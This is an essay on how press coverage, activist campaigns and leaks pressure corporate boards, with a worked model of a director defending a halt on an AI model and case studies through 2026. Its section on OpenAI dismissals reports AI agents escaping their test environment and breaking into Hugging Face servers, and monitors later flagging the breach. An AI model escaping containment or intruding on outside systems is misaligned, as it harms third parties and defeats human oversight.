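The researchers warn against applying their numbers to other countries, for three reasons. Russian companies badly wanted to borrow abroad again after the country's 1998 default. Hermitage was an unusually credible critic because it owned the shares and would lose money if their price fell. The companies were also naive about public relations, whereas a more sophisticated target would run its own campaign.

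Modern companies often counter bad press. Jiang, Xu and colleagues studied Chinese listed companies with connections to social media outlets in *Fight or Flee* (2025). Those outlets promoted favourable stories about the companies immediately after traditional media published unfavourable ones. A press campaign against a board today would probably meet more resistance than Browder did, unless the company's communications staff supported the campaign.

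### Takeovers, weak boards and executive pay

Studies elsewhere give mixed results. Liu and McConnell (2013), in *The role of the media in corporate governance*, examined 636 large acquisition attempts from 1990 to 2010 in which the bidder's share price fell when it announced the plan. Such a fall suggests that investors think the deal will waste money. Managers can respond by abandoning the deal, and the strength of their response depended on the amount and tone of press coverage.

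In this study, the press seems to have amplified a warning that investors had already given, though reporters may write more about deals that are already in trouble. A board that halts an AI model may get no such warning from investors. A private company has no daily share price, and a public company's price may fall even when the halt is wise.

Later research on takeovers supports this. In *Cross-Country Variation in the Effectiveness of the Media's Corporate Governance Role*, Kim found that news coverage made companies more likely to abandon value-destroying bids in countries with more social trust or more concern for shareholders' wealth. The degree of press freedom had no direct effect. This fits the claim that coverage gets its influence from shared norms. Professional reporters may not be necessary. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study of 303 value-reducing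 bids in which small investors' criticisms on internet message boards predicted withdrawal, even after accounting for press coverage and financial measures. The critics may have influenced the managers, or they may just have been good at spotting deals that would fail anyway.

Press coverage can affect managers' later careers. Liu, McConnell and Xu (2017) found in *The Power of the Pen Reconsidered* that the amount and tone of past coverage of large American companies affected how many outside board seats their former chief executives held after retirement. This is fairly direct evidence for the RC term, at least where the audience is other companies' boards.

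The press can also shame a whole board. Joe, Louis and Robinson (2009), in *Managers’ and Investors’ Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness*, studied companies on the magazine *BusinessWeek*’s lists of the worst boards. According to Talking Biz News, 34 of 50 such companies took observable steps to improve how they were run, including replacing the chief executive or the chair and adding outside directors. Joe and colleagues conclude that exposure forces corrective action and makes shareholders richer, though they call the published information "noisy".

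That 68% is hard to interpret because the lists reflected large investors' assessments of the boards. *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation* (Core, Guay and Larcker, 2008) notes that it is unclear whether the boards were responding to the coverage or to pressure from dissatisfied investors. Some of the changes may also have been for show. *Watchdog or lapdog*, a study of board independence, found that companies won favourable coverage with largely symbolic reforms that protected their managers. A board under attack might likewise announce an outside review to quiet the press without changing its decision.

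Core, Guay and Larcker's study is the main evidence against a strong effect. They collected more than 11,000 articles about chief executives' pay from 1994 to 2002 and identified the negative ones. Reporters chose their targets with some skill, since the share of negative articles was more closely related to excess pay, meaning pay above what the company's circumstances would predict, than to total pay. But Core and colleagues found no consistent evidence that pay fell after bad coverage and no sign that chief executives were more likely to leave.

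Unusually high pay tends to fall back, and Core and colleagues think this undermines an earlier study of 186 chief executives that found smaller raises after negative articles. Suppose a chief executive's pay jumps from $10 million to $30 million because of a one-off award. Newspapers attack the award, and a year later the pay is back to $10 million. It would have dropped without the articles. Anyone who studies boards criticised in their worst year could likewise credit the criticism for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

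Comparing companies that the press covered with those it ignored can also understate the effect of coverage, because directors may apply what they learn on one board to another. INSEAD Knowledge's *Boards Under Influence* reports that, among Canadian companies between 2004 and 2009, those the press ignored changed their governance as much as those it covered, provided that they shared directors with covered companies.

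One plausible reason coverage affects takeovers but not pay is that an announced bid is a single pending decision that the board can drop, while pay involves contracts, and next year's package will come up whatever happens to this one. Criticism of executive pay is also so common that it does little to shame any one company. Grasso was an exception, but a regulator was also asking questions. A safety halt is more like a bid because it is one identifiable decision, a short vote can undo it, and reporters can check every day whether it still stands.

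### A director defending a halt

With small changes, the inequality also describes a director who has voted to halt an AI model. In place of the manager's private benefit, let V be the value that the director personally places on keeping the halt. V includes a wish to prevent harm and a dislike of looking weak. The director holds firm as long as V is greater than the expected costs:

V > Σ (pᵢ × RCᵢ) + π × P

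Here π is the probability of losing the board seat and P is what that loss would cost the director. The numbers below are invented, with amounts in thousands of dollars. Suppose V is 80, meaning the director would give up $80,000 to keep the halt in place.

| Source of cost | Before the leak | After a selective leak | With an early explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff (p × RC) | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 1.0 × 20 = 20 |
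| Investors (p × RC) | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 1.0 × 25 = 25 |
| Other companies' boards (p × RC) | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Losing the seat (π × P) | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Total | 26 | 141 | 67 |

Before the leak, the halt's total burden on the director is 26, well below the 80 needed to change the director's vote. Then someone gives a reporter the revenue forecast and the margin of the vote but not the test results. The story publicizes the halt and makes the director look reckless, and investors start to discuss replacing the board. The burden rises to 141, so the director votes to lift the halt.

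The director gave in because of the story's slant and the threat to the seat, not publicity alone. If the story had raised each p but left the reputational costs and the risk of removal unchanged, the total would have been 70, and the director would have stood by the decision.

In the last column, the board explains the halt to staff and investors before the leak appears. This raises p, because the explanation spreads the news. But people who already know the reasons think less badly of the director when they read the article, and fewer of them call for the director's removal. The total is 67, and the halt stays in place.

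A late explanation achieves less because by then some engineers have accepted other jobs and some investors have taken a public position. If it lowered the total by only half as much, to 104, the director would still give in.

None of the numbers in the table depend on whether the model was dangerous. If the halt was a mistake based on a faulty test that nobody has noticed, but the director is just as sincere and the explanation sounds just as good, every figure stays the same and an early explanation protects a bad decision. If the danger was real but the board had promised a partner to keep the evidence secret, the board can't explain itself and the campaign succeeds. The truth can affect the result by making the director more determined or the explanation more convincing, but determined people are often wrong, and some true explanations can't be published.

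The director also feels only a small part of what is at stake. Whether the halt saves strangers from $50 million of harm or costs patients and customers $50 million in lost benefits, the director's decision depends on V, which is $80,000, and on equally personal costs.

The Russian study can't show how often coverage overturns good decisions, because Dyck and colleagues deliberately collected suspected abuses. Liu and McConnell's sample is similarly limited to bids that investors disliked. Both studies are evidence that pressure can undo decisions that were probably bad, but they lack a comparison group of sound decisions that came under the same pressure.

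A campaign also does not have to persuade a whole board. Suppose five directors voted 3 to 2 for the halt, the three in favour have V values of 60, 80 and 200, and they all face the costs in the table. With the early explanation, those costs total 67, so the director with a V of 60 changes sides and the board lifts the halt by 3 votes to 2.

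## Press tactics in proxy fights and activist investor campaigns

At a listed company, an opponent who can't persuade the directors can try to replace them. Activist investors, many of them hedge funds, buy shares to press for changes, and if the board refuses, they can start a proxy fight to elect their own candidates. Most of these campaigns are about money rather than safety, but they are unusually well documented because American law makes both sides publish much of what they tell shareholders.

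### The stages of a campaign

A campaign usually starts in private and becomes more public the longer the board resists. The stages can overlap, and most campaigns end before a vote. The rules below come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| Stage | What the press can add | What the rules require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private approach | An unspoken threat of publicity | A company that gives an investor important secret information must publish it, unless the investor agrees to keep it confidential |
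| Disclosed stake | Attention, and often a higher share price | The activist files a public form, Schedule 13D, soon after passing 5% |
| Public letter | Accusations that reporters can quote | If the letter seeks votes, the activist files it with the SEC on the day of first use |
| Long critical report | Research that saves reporters work | The same filing rule applies, and the report must not mislead |
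| Briefings to reporters | Claims about splits and support, often without a name attached | Conversations need no filing, but the ban on misleading voters covers them |
| Vote solicitation | Interviews, and news of how large funds will vote | Each side files a proxy statement and lists both sides' candidates on its voting card |
| Settlement or vote | Pressure to settle before the meeting | The company reports a major agreement or the result within four business days |

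An activist investor's private approach to a board depends on the threat of publicity. An activist asking for two board seats rarely has to mention a press campaign, because the directors have seen such campaigns at other companies. Many boards settle, and large index funds object that these private deals exclude them even though they own far more of the stock than the activist does.

Schedule 13D discloses an activist investor's identity, funding and plans. NIRI's *New Rules Significantly Improve Timely Ownership Reporting by Activist Investors* explains that an activist now has five business days to file it and two to file an amendment, while the old rules allowed ten days for the first filing. The change took effect in February 2024, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Beneficial Ownership Reporting*.

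The lost days were worth money to activists. Suppose a company's shares trade at $40 and rise 7% when an activist discloses its stake. An activist that buys another 2 million shares before filing gains $5.6 million on them. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce objected in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on Final Rules Regarding Beneficial Ownership* that people will not look for ways to improve companies unless it pays, so faster disclosure could mean fewer useful campaigns.

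The public may also learn more about who is funding a campaign. Under SEC staff guidance from July 2026, an activist that sets up a fund to target one company may have to name each investor in it, according to DLA Piper's *SEC Staff issues guidance on activist hedge fund Schedule 13D disclosures* (2026). Backers who intend to finance a solicitation and who actively take part in it may have to file information about themselves, according to Governance Intelligence.

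Rule 14a-9, the SEC's rule on misleading statements, is stricter than any rule that governs an ordinary leak. It forbids making false statements to voters and leaving out an important fact if the omission makes the rest misleading. Its examples of what may mislead include attacks on someone's character without a factual basis and claims, before the meeting, about how the vote is going. Because the rule covers omissions, a participant in a proxy fight can break the law with a selective leak in which every sentence is accurate, but the SEC would have to identify the source before it could act.

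Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") bars companies from giving important news only to selected investors or analysts. It does not cover disclosures to reporters, so a chief executive can give a newspaper an exclusive without publishing the same facts elsewhere. The regulation applies only to the company and people acting for it, which excludes activists and directors who leak in breach of a duty of confidence.

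The largest shareholders often say little in public. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that SEC staff revised their guidance on shareholder engagement in February 2025. Under the revision, a fund that makes its vote for directors conditional on a change at the company may lose the right to report its ownership on a shorter form. Index funds have good reason to avoid this, and their caution makes a leak about how they plan to vote more newsworthy.

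The SEC may soon require less disclosure from shareholders who try to influence a vote without running candidates. Since 1992, these shareholders have been able to campaign without the expensive filings of a full proxy fight, according to the law firm Pomerantz (2026). Those with more than $5 million in shares must file a notice of any written material they send out. Smaller shareholders used to file notices voluntarily as a cheap way to publish their arguments, but SEC staff now object to that, according to National Law Review's *SEC Updates Proxy Rules and Schedules C&DIs* (2026).

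On 16 September 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish these notices and to rescind Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders put proposals into a company's own voting materials. The commission's chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), argues in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8* that Congress never gave the commission authority over shareholder proposals and that the states should decide. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that reporters would lose an important source of documents. The changes were still proposals on 20 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commented on them in its *Letter on Proxy Solicitation Modernization* (2026).

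If the notices end, a large fund could still write to other shareholders, but reporters would see the letter only if someone sent it to them. Activists would probably adapt. *How Investors Are Adapting to the SEC’s Deregulatory Agenda*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes investors turning to lawsuits and to campaigns against individual boards as the rules loosen.

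### Telling other funds first

Some activists tell other funds about a campaign before they announce it, which is called tipping. The funds buy early and profit when the price jumps, and the activist gains shareholders who will probably vote its way. Suppose an activist owns 6% of a company and tips five funds that each buy 2%, so that together they hold 16%. If 80% of the shares vote, a majority takes just over 40%, so the group holds about two-fifths of the votes the activist needs before other shareholders have heard of the campaign.

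*Investors Often Leak Their Plans to a Favored Few* (Pulliam, Chung and Benoit, 2014) describes tipping off other investors as a standard activist tactic. Investors who bet on falling prices do it too. According to a person close to the matter, the investment firm Muddy Waters tipped off three other firms before it attacked the accounting of Rino, a Chinese company, in November 2010. Rino's shares fell 28% in two days, and one of the three firms made more than $1 million.

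*The Wall Street Journal* analysed 975 activist announcements from 2007 onwards, as Fox Business' *WSJ: Activists Tip Off Some Investors Before Unleashing Campaigns* reports. In the ten trading days before each announcement, the target's shares beat the market by 3.2% on average. Activists tipping off other investors could explain that, but so could the activists' own purchases, since many were still buying then.

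Flugum, Lee and Souther (2023), in *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, looked for tipped investors more directly, using download records from EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. They counted a computer address as suspicious if it belonged to an investment firm and was used to download information about the target in the ten days before the disclosure, but not in the previous 50 days. This had to happen in at least two campaigns by the same activist (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors*, 2020). They found evidence of a network through which activists' plans reached other investors early. Some matches may be coincidence, since a firm that looks up hundreds of companies will sometimes look up a target by chance.

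An activist can often legally tell other investors about its plans before announcing them, because insider trading law mostly punishes people who misuse information they had a duty to protect, and the activist's plans belong to it. But the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) came with guidance that makes such tips riskier. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2023) explains that if a large shareholder tells others about a coming Schedule 13D filing so that they will buy, and they buy because of the tip, they may all count as a single group. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that this may trigger filing duties for both sides. An activist can still give a newspaper the story the night before it files, because the reporter doesn't buy shares.

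Information also seems to leak more once an activist's candidate has joined a board. *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* examined 635,450 company announcements from 2000 to 2016 and measured how far share prices moved before the news became public. This leakage rose by 25 to 27 percentage points at companies that appointed an activist's nominee, relative to similar companies. The figure reflects trading rather than leaks to reporters, but a director who shares information with a fund might well share it with the press too.

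### How often activists succeed

*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and Thomas, 2008), the standard study, covers about 1,000 American campaigns by hedge funds from 2001 to 2006. Funds that stated a specific goal achieved it fully about 41% of the time and partly another 26%. The target's shares beat the market by about 7% around the announcement and kept the gain over the following year.

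These rates do not measure how much publicity helps. About half of the funds said only that they would talk to management about raising the company's value, and roughly a third made formal proposals or criticised the company publicly. Only about 13% launched a proxy fight. Funds will also tend to target boards they expect to give way. The study mostly found campaigns through Schedule 13D filings, so it would have missed private approaches by investors who gave up before reaching 5%.

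Activism has remained common. Investment banks counted roughly 240 new campaigns worldwide in 2024 and a record of roughly 255 in 2025. These totals are not comparable with the 2008 study's figures because they cover larger companies and use different definitions.

### Hewlett-Packard's voicemail

In September 2001, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) announced that it would buy its competitor Compaq for about $25 billion in shares. HP's share price fell by about 19% the next day. Walter Hewlett, a director and the son of one of the founders, had voted for the deal in the boardroom, but on 6 November he said he would vote his family's shares against it. He then campaigned against the merger with public letters, newspaper advertisements and long filings on why it would fail.

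Hewlett-Packard responded in January 2002 with a letter to shareholders that described Walter Hewlett as a musician and academic who had never worked at the company. The description was accurate, but it drew wide criticism as a personal attack. The company gained more in early March, when Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large funds on how to vote, recommended the merger with Compaq.

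Hewlett-Packard's shareholders voted on the merger on 19 March. Two days earlier, the chief executive, Carly Fiorina, had told the finance chief, Bob Wayman, in a voicemail that the company might have to "do something extraordinary" to win over two large shareholders, Deutsche Bank and Northern Trust. Deutsche Bank's fund managers first voted about 17 million shares against the merger, then changed those votes to support it shortly before the polls closed. The bank was also working for Hewlett-Packard on the deal.

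Hewlett sued on 28 March, alleging that the company had improperly won the bank's votes. On 10 April, the *San Jose Mercury News* published the leaked voicemail. The leak embarrassed Fiorina, but the polls had closed three weeks earlier, so no shareholder could change a vote because of it. The Delaware court decided the dispute after a three-day trial with documents and sworn testimony, ruling on 30 April that Hewlett had not proved that the company bought or coerced the votes.

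The final count was about 838.4 million shares in favour and 793.1 million against, or 51.4% to 48.6%. Deutsche Bank's switch had moved the margin by about 34 million, because each switched share took a vote from one side and gave it to the other. Without the switch, the company would still have won by about 11 million. But the suspicion had some basis. In 2003, the SEC fined the bank's fund management arm $750,000 for failing to tell its clients about the conflict of interest.

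Hewlett's public campaign nearly defeated a merger that the whole board had approved, and he started with the support of family members and foundations holding about 18% of the votes. The leak achieved little. Hewlett-Packard became better known for leaks a few years later, when it investigated its own directors.

### Letters that hurt their writers

Bill Ackman, who ran the hedge fund Pershing Square, owned about 18% of the department store chain J.C. Penney and sat on its board. He had helped recruit a chief executive, Ron Johnson, whose changes to prices and stores drove away customers. Sales fell by a quarter in 2012. The board dismissed Johnson in April 2013 and brought back his predecessor, Mike Ullman, while it looked for a permanent chief executive.

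On 8 August, Ackman sent the other directors a letter demanding a faster search, and gave it to the press. The chairman, Thomas Engibous, publicly called the letter "disruptive and counterproductive". The next day, Ackman released a second letter, which called for Engibous to be replaced. By 13 August, Ackman had left the board, while Ullman and Engibous stayed. Ackman sold his shares later that month at a loss of nearly half a billion dollars.

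He was right that the company needed a permanent chief executive, and he would lose a fortune if it failed, but he was a less credible critic because he had championed the last chief executive. Publishing his letters to fellow directors also gave them a reason to unite against him that was unrelated to the search. Directors cannot speak openly if they expect to read their comments in the newspaper, as a JD Supra guide on boardroom confidentiality points out. An AI company's safety director who publishes a letter about a rejected proposal to halt work would also risk uniting the board against them, though losing the seat may be worth it if the danger is serious enough.

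On 31 January 2017, the hedge fund Elliott Management began a public campaign to replace Klaus Kleinfeld, the chief executive of Arconic, a metal parts maker that had been part of Alcoa. Elliott nominated five directors, published a presentation hundreds of slides long and mailed shareholders a small video player. The board defended Kleinfeld for eleven weeks.

In April, Kleinfeld wrote to Elliott's founder, Paul Singer, without telling the board. His letter hinted at embarrassing stories about Singer's behaviour in Berlin during the 2006 football World Cup. Elliott's lawyer took the letter to Arconic's directors and described it as a possible threat. On 17 April, the company announced Kleinfeld's departure and said the letter showed poor judgement. It insisted that he was not leaving because of Elliott's criticisms of his performance. On 22 May, three days before the shareholder meeting,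 Elliott and Arconic settled, and three of Elliott's candidates joined the board.

Elliott had failed to remove Kleinfeld by arguing about profit margins, but he lost his job within a week of sending one letter. As in the Russian cases, the cause was a breach of shared norms. Shareholders can disagree about margins, but few will defend a chief executive who appears to threaten a critic. The campaign still mattered, because Kleinfeld is unlikely to have written the letter without it, and an approaching vote made it harder for the directors to keep him.

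### Disney and the early count

Nelson Peltz, the founder of the hedge fund Trian, wanted a seat on Disney's board. He dropped his first attempt in February 2023, after the company announced large cost cuts. Late that year, he came back with control of about $3 billion in shares, many of them owned by Ike Perlmutter, a former Disney executive. He nominated himself and Jay Rasulo, Disney's former finance chief.

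On 4 March 2024, Trian published a report of more than 130 pages on Disney's strategy, pay and succession planning. Disney answered with letters, endorsements from well-known people and a cartoon in which Ludwig Von Drake, Donald Duck's uncle, explained how to vote. Peltz then questioned in a *Financial Times* interview why Marvel should make films with all-female or all-Black casts, and coverage moved from Disney's share price to his views. Institutional Shareholder Services, one of the two main proxy advisory firms, still backed him, while the other, Glass Lewis, backed Disney.

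On 2 April, the day before the meeting, Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* reported from unnamed sources that Disney had enough votes to win. Vote-gathering firms can see many of the votes as they come in, so such a report can be well informed. It can also affect the vote, because shareholders may change their votes until the polls close, and a fund that wants good relations with the winner might switch to the side reported to be ahead. This is presumably why Rule 14a-9 lists early claims about results among its examples of statements that may be misleading.

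In this case, the reports were right and probably made little difference. Peltz received about 31% of the votes and the director he came closest to replacing received about 63%, a gap too large to have come from a few funds switching late. If the race had been as close as Hewlett-Packard's, a false report that one side had already won might have decided it.

Peltz lost the vote at Disney, but the company's shares rose during the fight, and according to press reports he sold his whole stake within two months at a profit of about $1 billion. An activist can therefore profit from a loud campaign that fails, which is one reason to discount the confidence activists express in public.

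### Thirty-three hours at Automattic

On 9 September 2026, the board of Automattic, the private company that owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, voted to put its founder and chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, on paid leave. He broke the news himself in a message to all staff, accusing three directors and the finance chief, Mark Davies, of conspiring behind his back. The first press report, 404 Media's *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'* (2026), quoted this and other internal messages. Mullenweg said that he had received the resolution 50 minutes before the meeting and that the board had refused him even a few hours to consult a lawyer.

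Toni Schneider, one of the three directors, confirmed the decision to staff and named Davies interim chief executive, but gave no reason. The first story therefore included a specific grievance from Mullenweg but only an expression of confidence in Davies from the board. Mullenweg also replied to a discussion of the news on Reddit and reposted messages of support, according to *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days* (Dina, 2026).

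Mullenweg was back in control after 33 hours and 20 minutes. On the Saturday, a spokesperson said he had the board's full support. Schneider and another director, Sue Decker, resigned, and Mullenweg removed the third, Ann Dunwoody. By the end of the month he had appointed four new directors, according to The Next Web's *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg* (2026).

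Mullenweg's voting power explains this outcome better than publicity does. He said in 2024 that he controlled 84% of the votes. Mullenweg (2021) wrote that every funding round since 2011 had given him the right to vote the new investors' shares. Delaware law generally lets holders of a majority of the votes remove directors, usually in writing and without a meeting. If Automattic follows those rules and Mullenweg still had his 84%, he could have replaced the board within hours.

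Nobody involved has confirmed that this is what happened. According to Techstrong.it, the company has not said whether the voting arrangements are still in place. *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a person familiar with BlackRock's investment who learned of the board's vote from the news and could not understand how Mullenweg had reversed it. That is odd, because BlackRock took part in the funding round that Mullenweg described in 2021. Perhaps the terms had changed, or the person did not know them.

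The directors have never explained publicly why they acted, so outsiders can't tell whether Mullenweg's return corrected a mistake or undid a sound decision. A public explanation might have protected the directors' reputations, but Mullenweg would still have had the votes to overrule them.

### Boards with no shareholders to ask

The SEC's rules on stakes and votes mostly cover companies with publicly traded shares. They do not cover nonprofits or most private companies, including many AI developers. Someone who campaigns in the press against a nonprofit board's halt therefore does not have to file anything or name any backers, and the ban on misleading omissions does not apply. Defamation law does apply, but a source who leaks three genuine documents and withholds seven others will rarely break it.

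An election can also settle a dispute. Hewlett-Packard's directors faced months of hostile coverage, but they could complete the merger once they had 51.4% of the votes and the court had ruled. Disney's directors knew when their fight would end. When a nonprofit board faces a similar campaign, its staff and partners have no agreed way to settle the dispute, and its opponents can keep pressing until enough directors give up. The two-thirds success rate for hedge funds is therefore a poor guide to how often campaigns against such boards succeed. That rate could be higher, because these boards cannot end the dispute by winning a vote, or lower, because nobody can vote them out.

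A shareholder vote would not necessarily protect a safety halt, though. Suppose a listed company delays a model for a year, its shares fall by 15%, and an activist nominates directors who promise to release the model. The voters have lost money, and most of the people the model might hurt own no shares. The activist could win without filing a document late or misleading anyone.

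## Leak investigations, and leaks by staff who want more caution

Finding out who leaked information can harm a board more than the leak itself, as Hewlett-Packard learned a few years after the Compaq vote.

### Hewlett-Packard looks for its leaker

In January 2005, *The Wall Street Journal* described private talks among Hewlett-Packard's directors about moving some of Carly Fiorina's duties to other executives. The board dismissed her about two weeks later. Patricia Dunn, who then became chair, had private investigators look for the source of the leak, but they failed to find it. A year later, the news site CNET published an account of a directors' retreat, with comments from an unnamed source about the company's long-term strategy. The comments were bland and mostly favourable to the company, but Dunn started a second investigation.

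This time the investigators obtained the phone records of directors, employees and nine journalists by pretexting, which means pretending to be someone to get that person's records. They also followed some of their targets and sent a CNET reporter an email from an invented informant, with tracking software attached, hoping she would forward it to her source.

The phone records pointed to George Keyworth, a long-serving director, who admitted that he had spoken to CNET. On 18 May 2006, the board asked him to resign, but he refused. Another director, the venture capitalist Tom Perkins, immediately resigned in protest at the investigation. The company told the SEC that Perkins had left but not why. He spent the summer demanding a correction, learned that an impostor had obtained his own phone records, and took his complaint to the authorities. *Newsweek* published the story in early September.

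Dunn and Keyworth both left the board before the end of the month. The general counsel, Ann Baskins, resigned on the day of a congressional hearing and declined to answer questions there. Dunn testified that she had believed the methods were legal. In October, California's attorney general charged Dunn, a company lawyer and three investigators with felonies. A judge dismissed the case against Dunn in 2007. The lawyer and two of the investigators pleaded no contest to a misdemeanour, and the third pleaded guilty in a federal case. Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle the state's civil claims.

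The board had a real grievance because Keyworth had broken its confidence, and the investigators correctly identified him as the leaker. But they did so by deceiving phone companies and spying on reporters, so the public remembers the scandal as the board's misconduct rather than his. The scandal mostly hurt the directors. Customers seem to have cared little, and that autumn the company overtook Dell as the world's largest seller of personal computers.

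### Theranos goes after its former staff

Theranos, a blood-testing company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. In 2014, an employee, Tyler Shultz, wrote to Holmes with concerns about the accuracy of the tests and the company's quality checks. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sent an insulting reply, and Shultz resigned. He and a former colleague, Erika Cheung, later became sources for John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal*.

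Theranos went after the two former employees before Carreyrou had published anything. Its lawyers confronted Shultz at the home of his grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, who sat on the company's board. Private investigators followed both former employees. Shultz refused to sign the documents the lawyers gave him, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Holmes also appealed to Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the newspaper's parent company and had invested about $125 million in Theranos, but he declined to interfere.

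When the first article appeared in October 2015, Theranos blamed it on "inexperienced and disgruntled former employees". Cheung had also written to the federal agency that regulates laboratories, and its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company voided two years of results from its own machines. It closed in 2018, and in 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud.

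Theranos's threats protected its reputation for a few months, but once inspectors confirmed the central accusation, the threats looked like evidence that the company had known it was true. Even so, an outsider can learn very little about whether leakers are right from the fact that a company is hunting for them. Hewlett-Packard and Theranos both hired investigators and spoke of protecting confidential information, although Hewlett-Packard was after a director who had gossiped about strategy and Theranos was after people who had exposed a danger to patients.

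### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 leaves outsiders with the same difficulty. In July, OpenAI had revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of the three researchers worked on the investigation. They were Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

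The dismissals became public on 1 October. A spokesperson said the three had violated "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026). OpenAI later said that the violations had happened more than once and went beyond work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

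The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to the company's safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source for an article in the technology publication *The Information* about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their own work on limits that several companies might accept. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals.

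Each of the three describes a different reason for being dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that in his exit call the company objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, had reported it within minutes.

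More details of the investigation emerged in late October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

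Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak because careful people also use them for innocent reasons. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a safety researcher leaked designs. If 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers use disappearing messages, learning that this researcher uses them raises the chance only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. An innocent researcher who uses them also loses the messages that would have been the best way to clear them.

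The company's account and the researchers' account could both be largely true. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its rules on outside contacts during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, the researchers may have been doing something that managers had tolerated for months and that the company then decided to treat as misconduct. Pozen found similar conduct in government, neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden.

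OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared or who received it. It is also unclear what the written rules were at the time, or whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. The last point is especially important because managers who enforce a rule only against critics are punishing criticism, even if the critics broke the rule.

Privacy may explain OpenAI's public silence, but it is a much weaker reason for not giving the accused employees the details. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three directly. Rumours have circulated among staff, including one about a shared board-level memo. Korbak and colleagues say nobody raised the memo with them, so they had no chance to respond.

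The dismissals have somewhat damaged OpenAI's credibility, whatever the investigators found. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Riley notes that OpenAI had already fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, and that one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

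### Leaks that favour slowing down

Most of the leakers described so far were protecting a business or a position. In 2026, people who wanted AI companies to be more careful also used the press.

The House Democrats' letter cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers say OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter. Congress might never have learned of them without the newspaper report.

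Constantin reports that OpenAI later ran new monitors on a replay of the incident, and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the employees' complaint, although monitors built after a break-in are likely to be good at detecting that break-in.

Another leak concerned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). He then told staff that he did not plan to pay the second half and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). On 2 October, the news site Semafor published *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which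 draws on internal OpenAI Slack messages.

The title credits the employees, and they probably did have an influence. But *The New York Times* had reported Brockman's change of mind on 30 September, two days before the messages appeared, so publishing the messages cannot have caused it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that some researchers had already criticised the fund openly. Curi writes that executives listen to these researchers because the best of them are extremely scarce, and a few have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the company can't replace someone, that person's threat to resign can be effective without press coverage.

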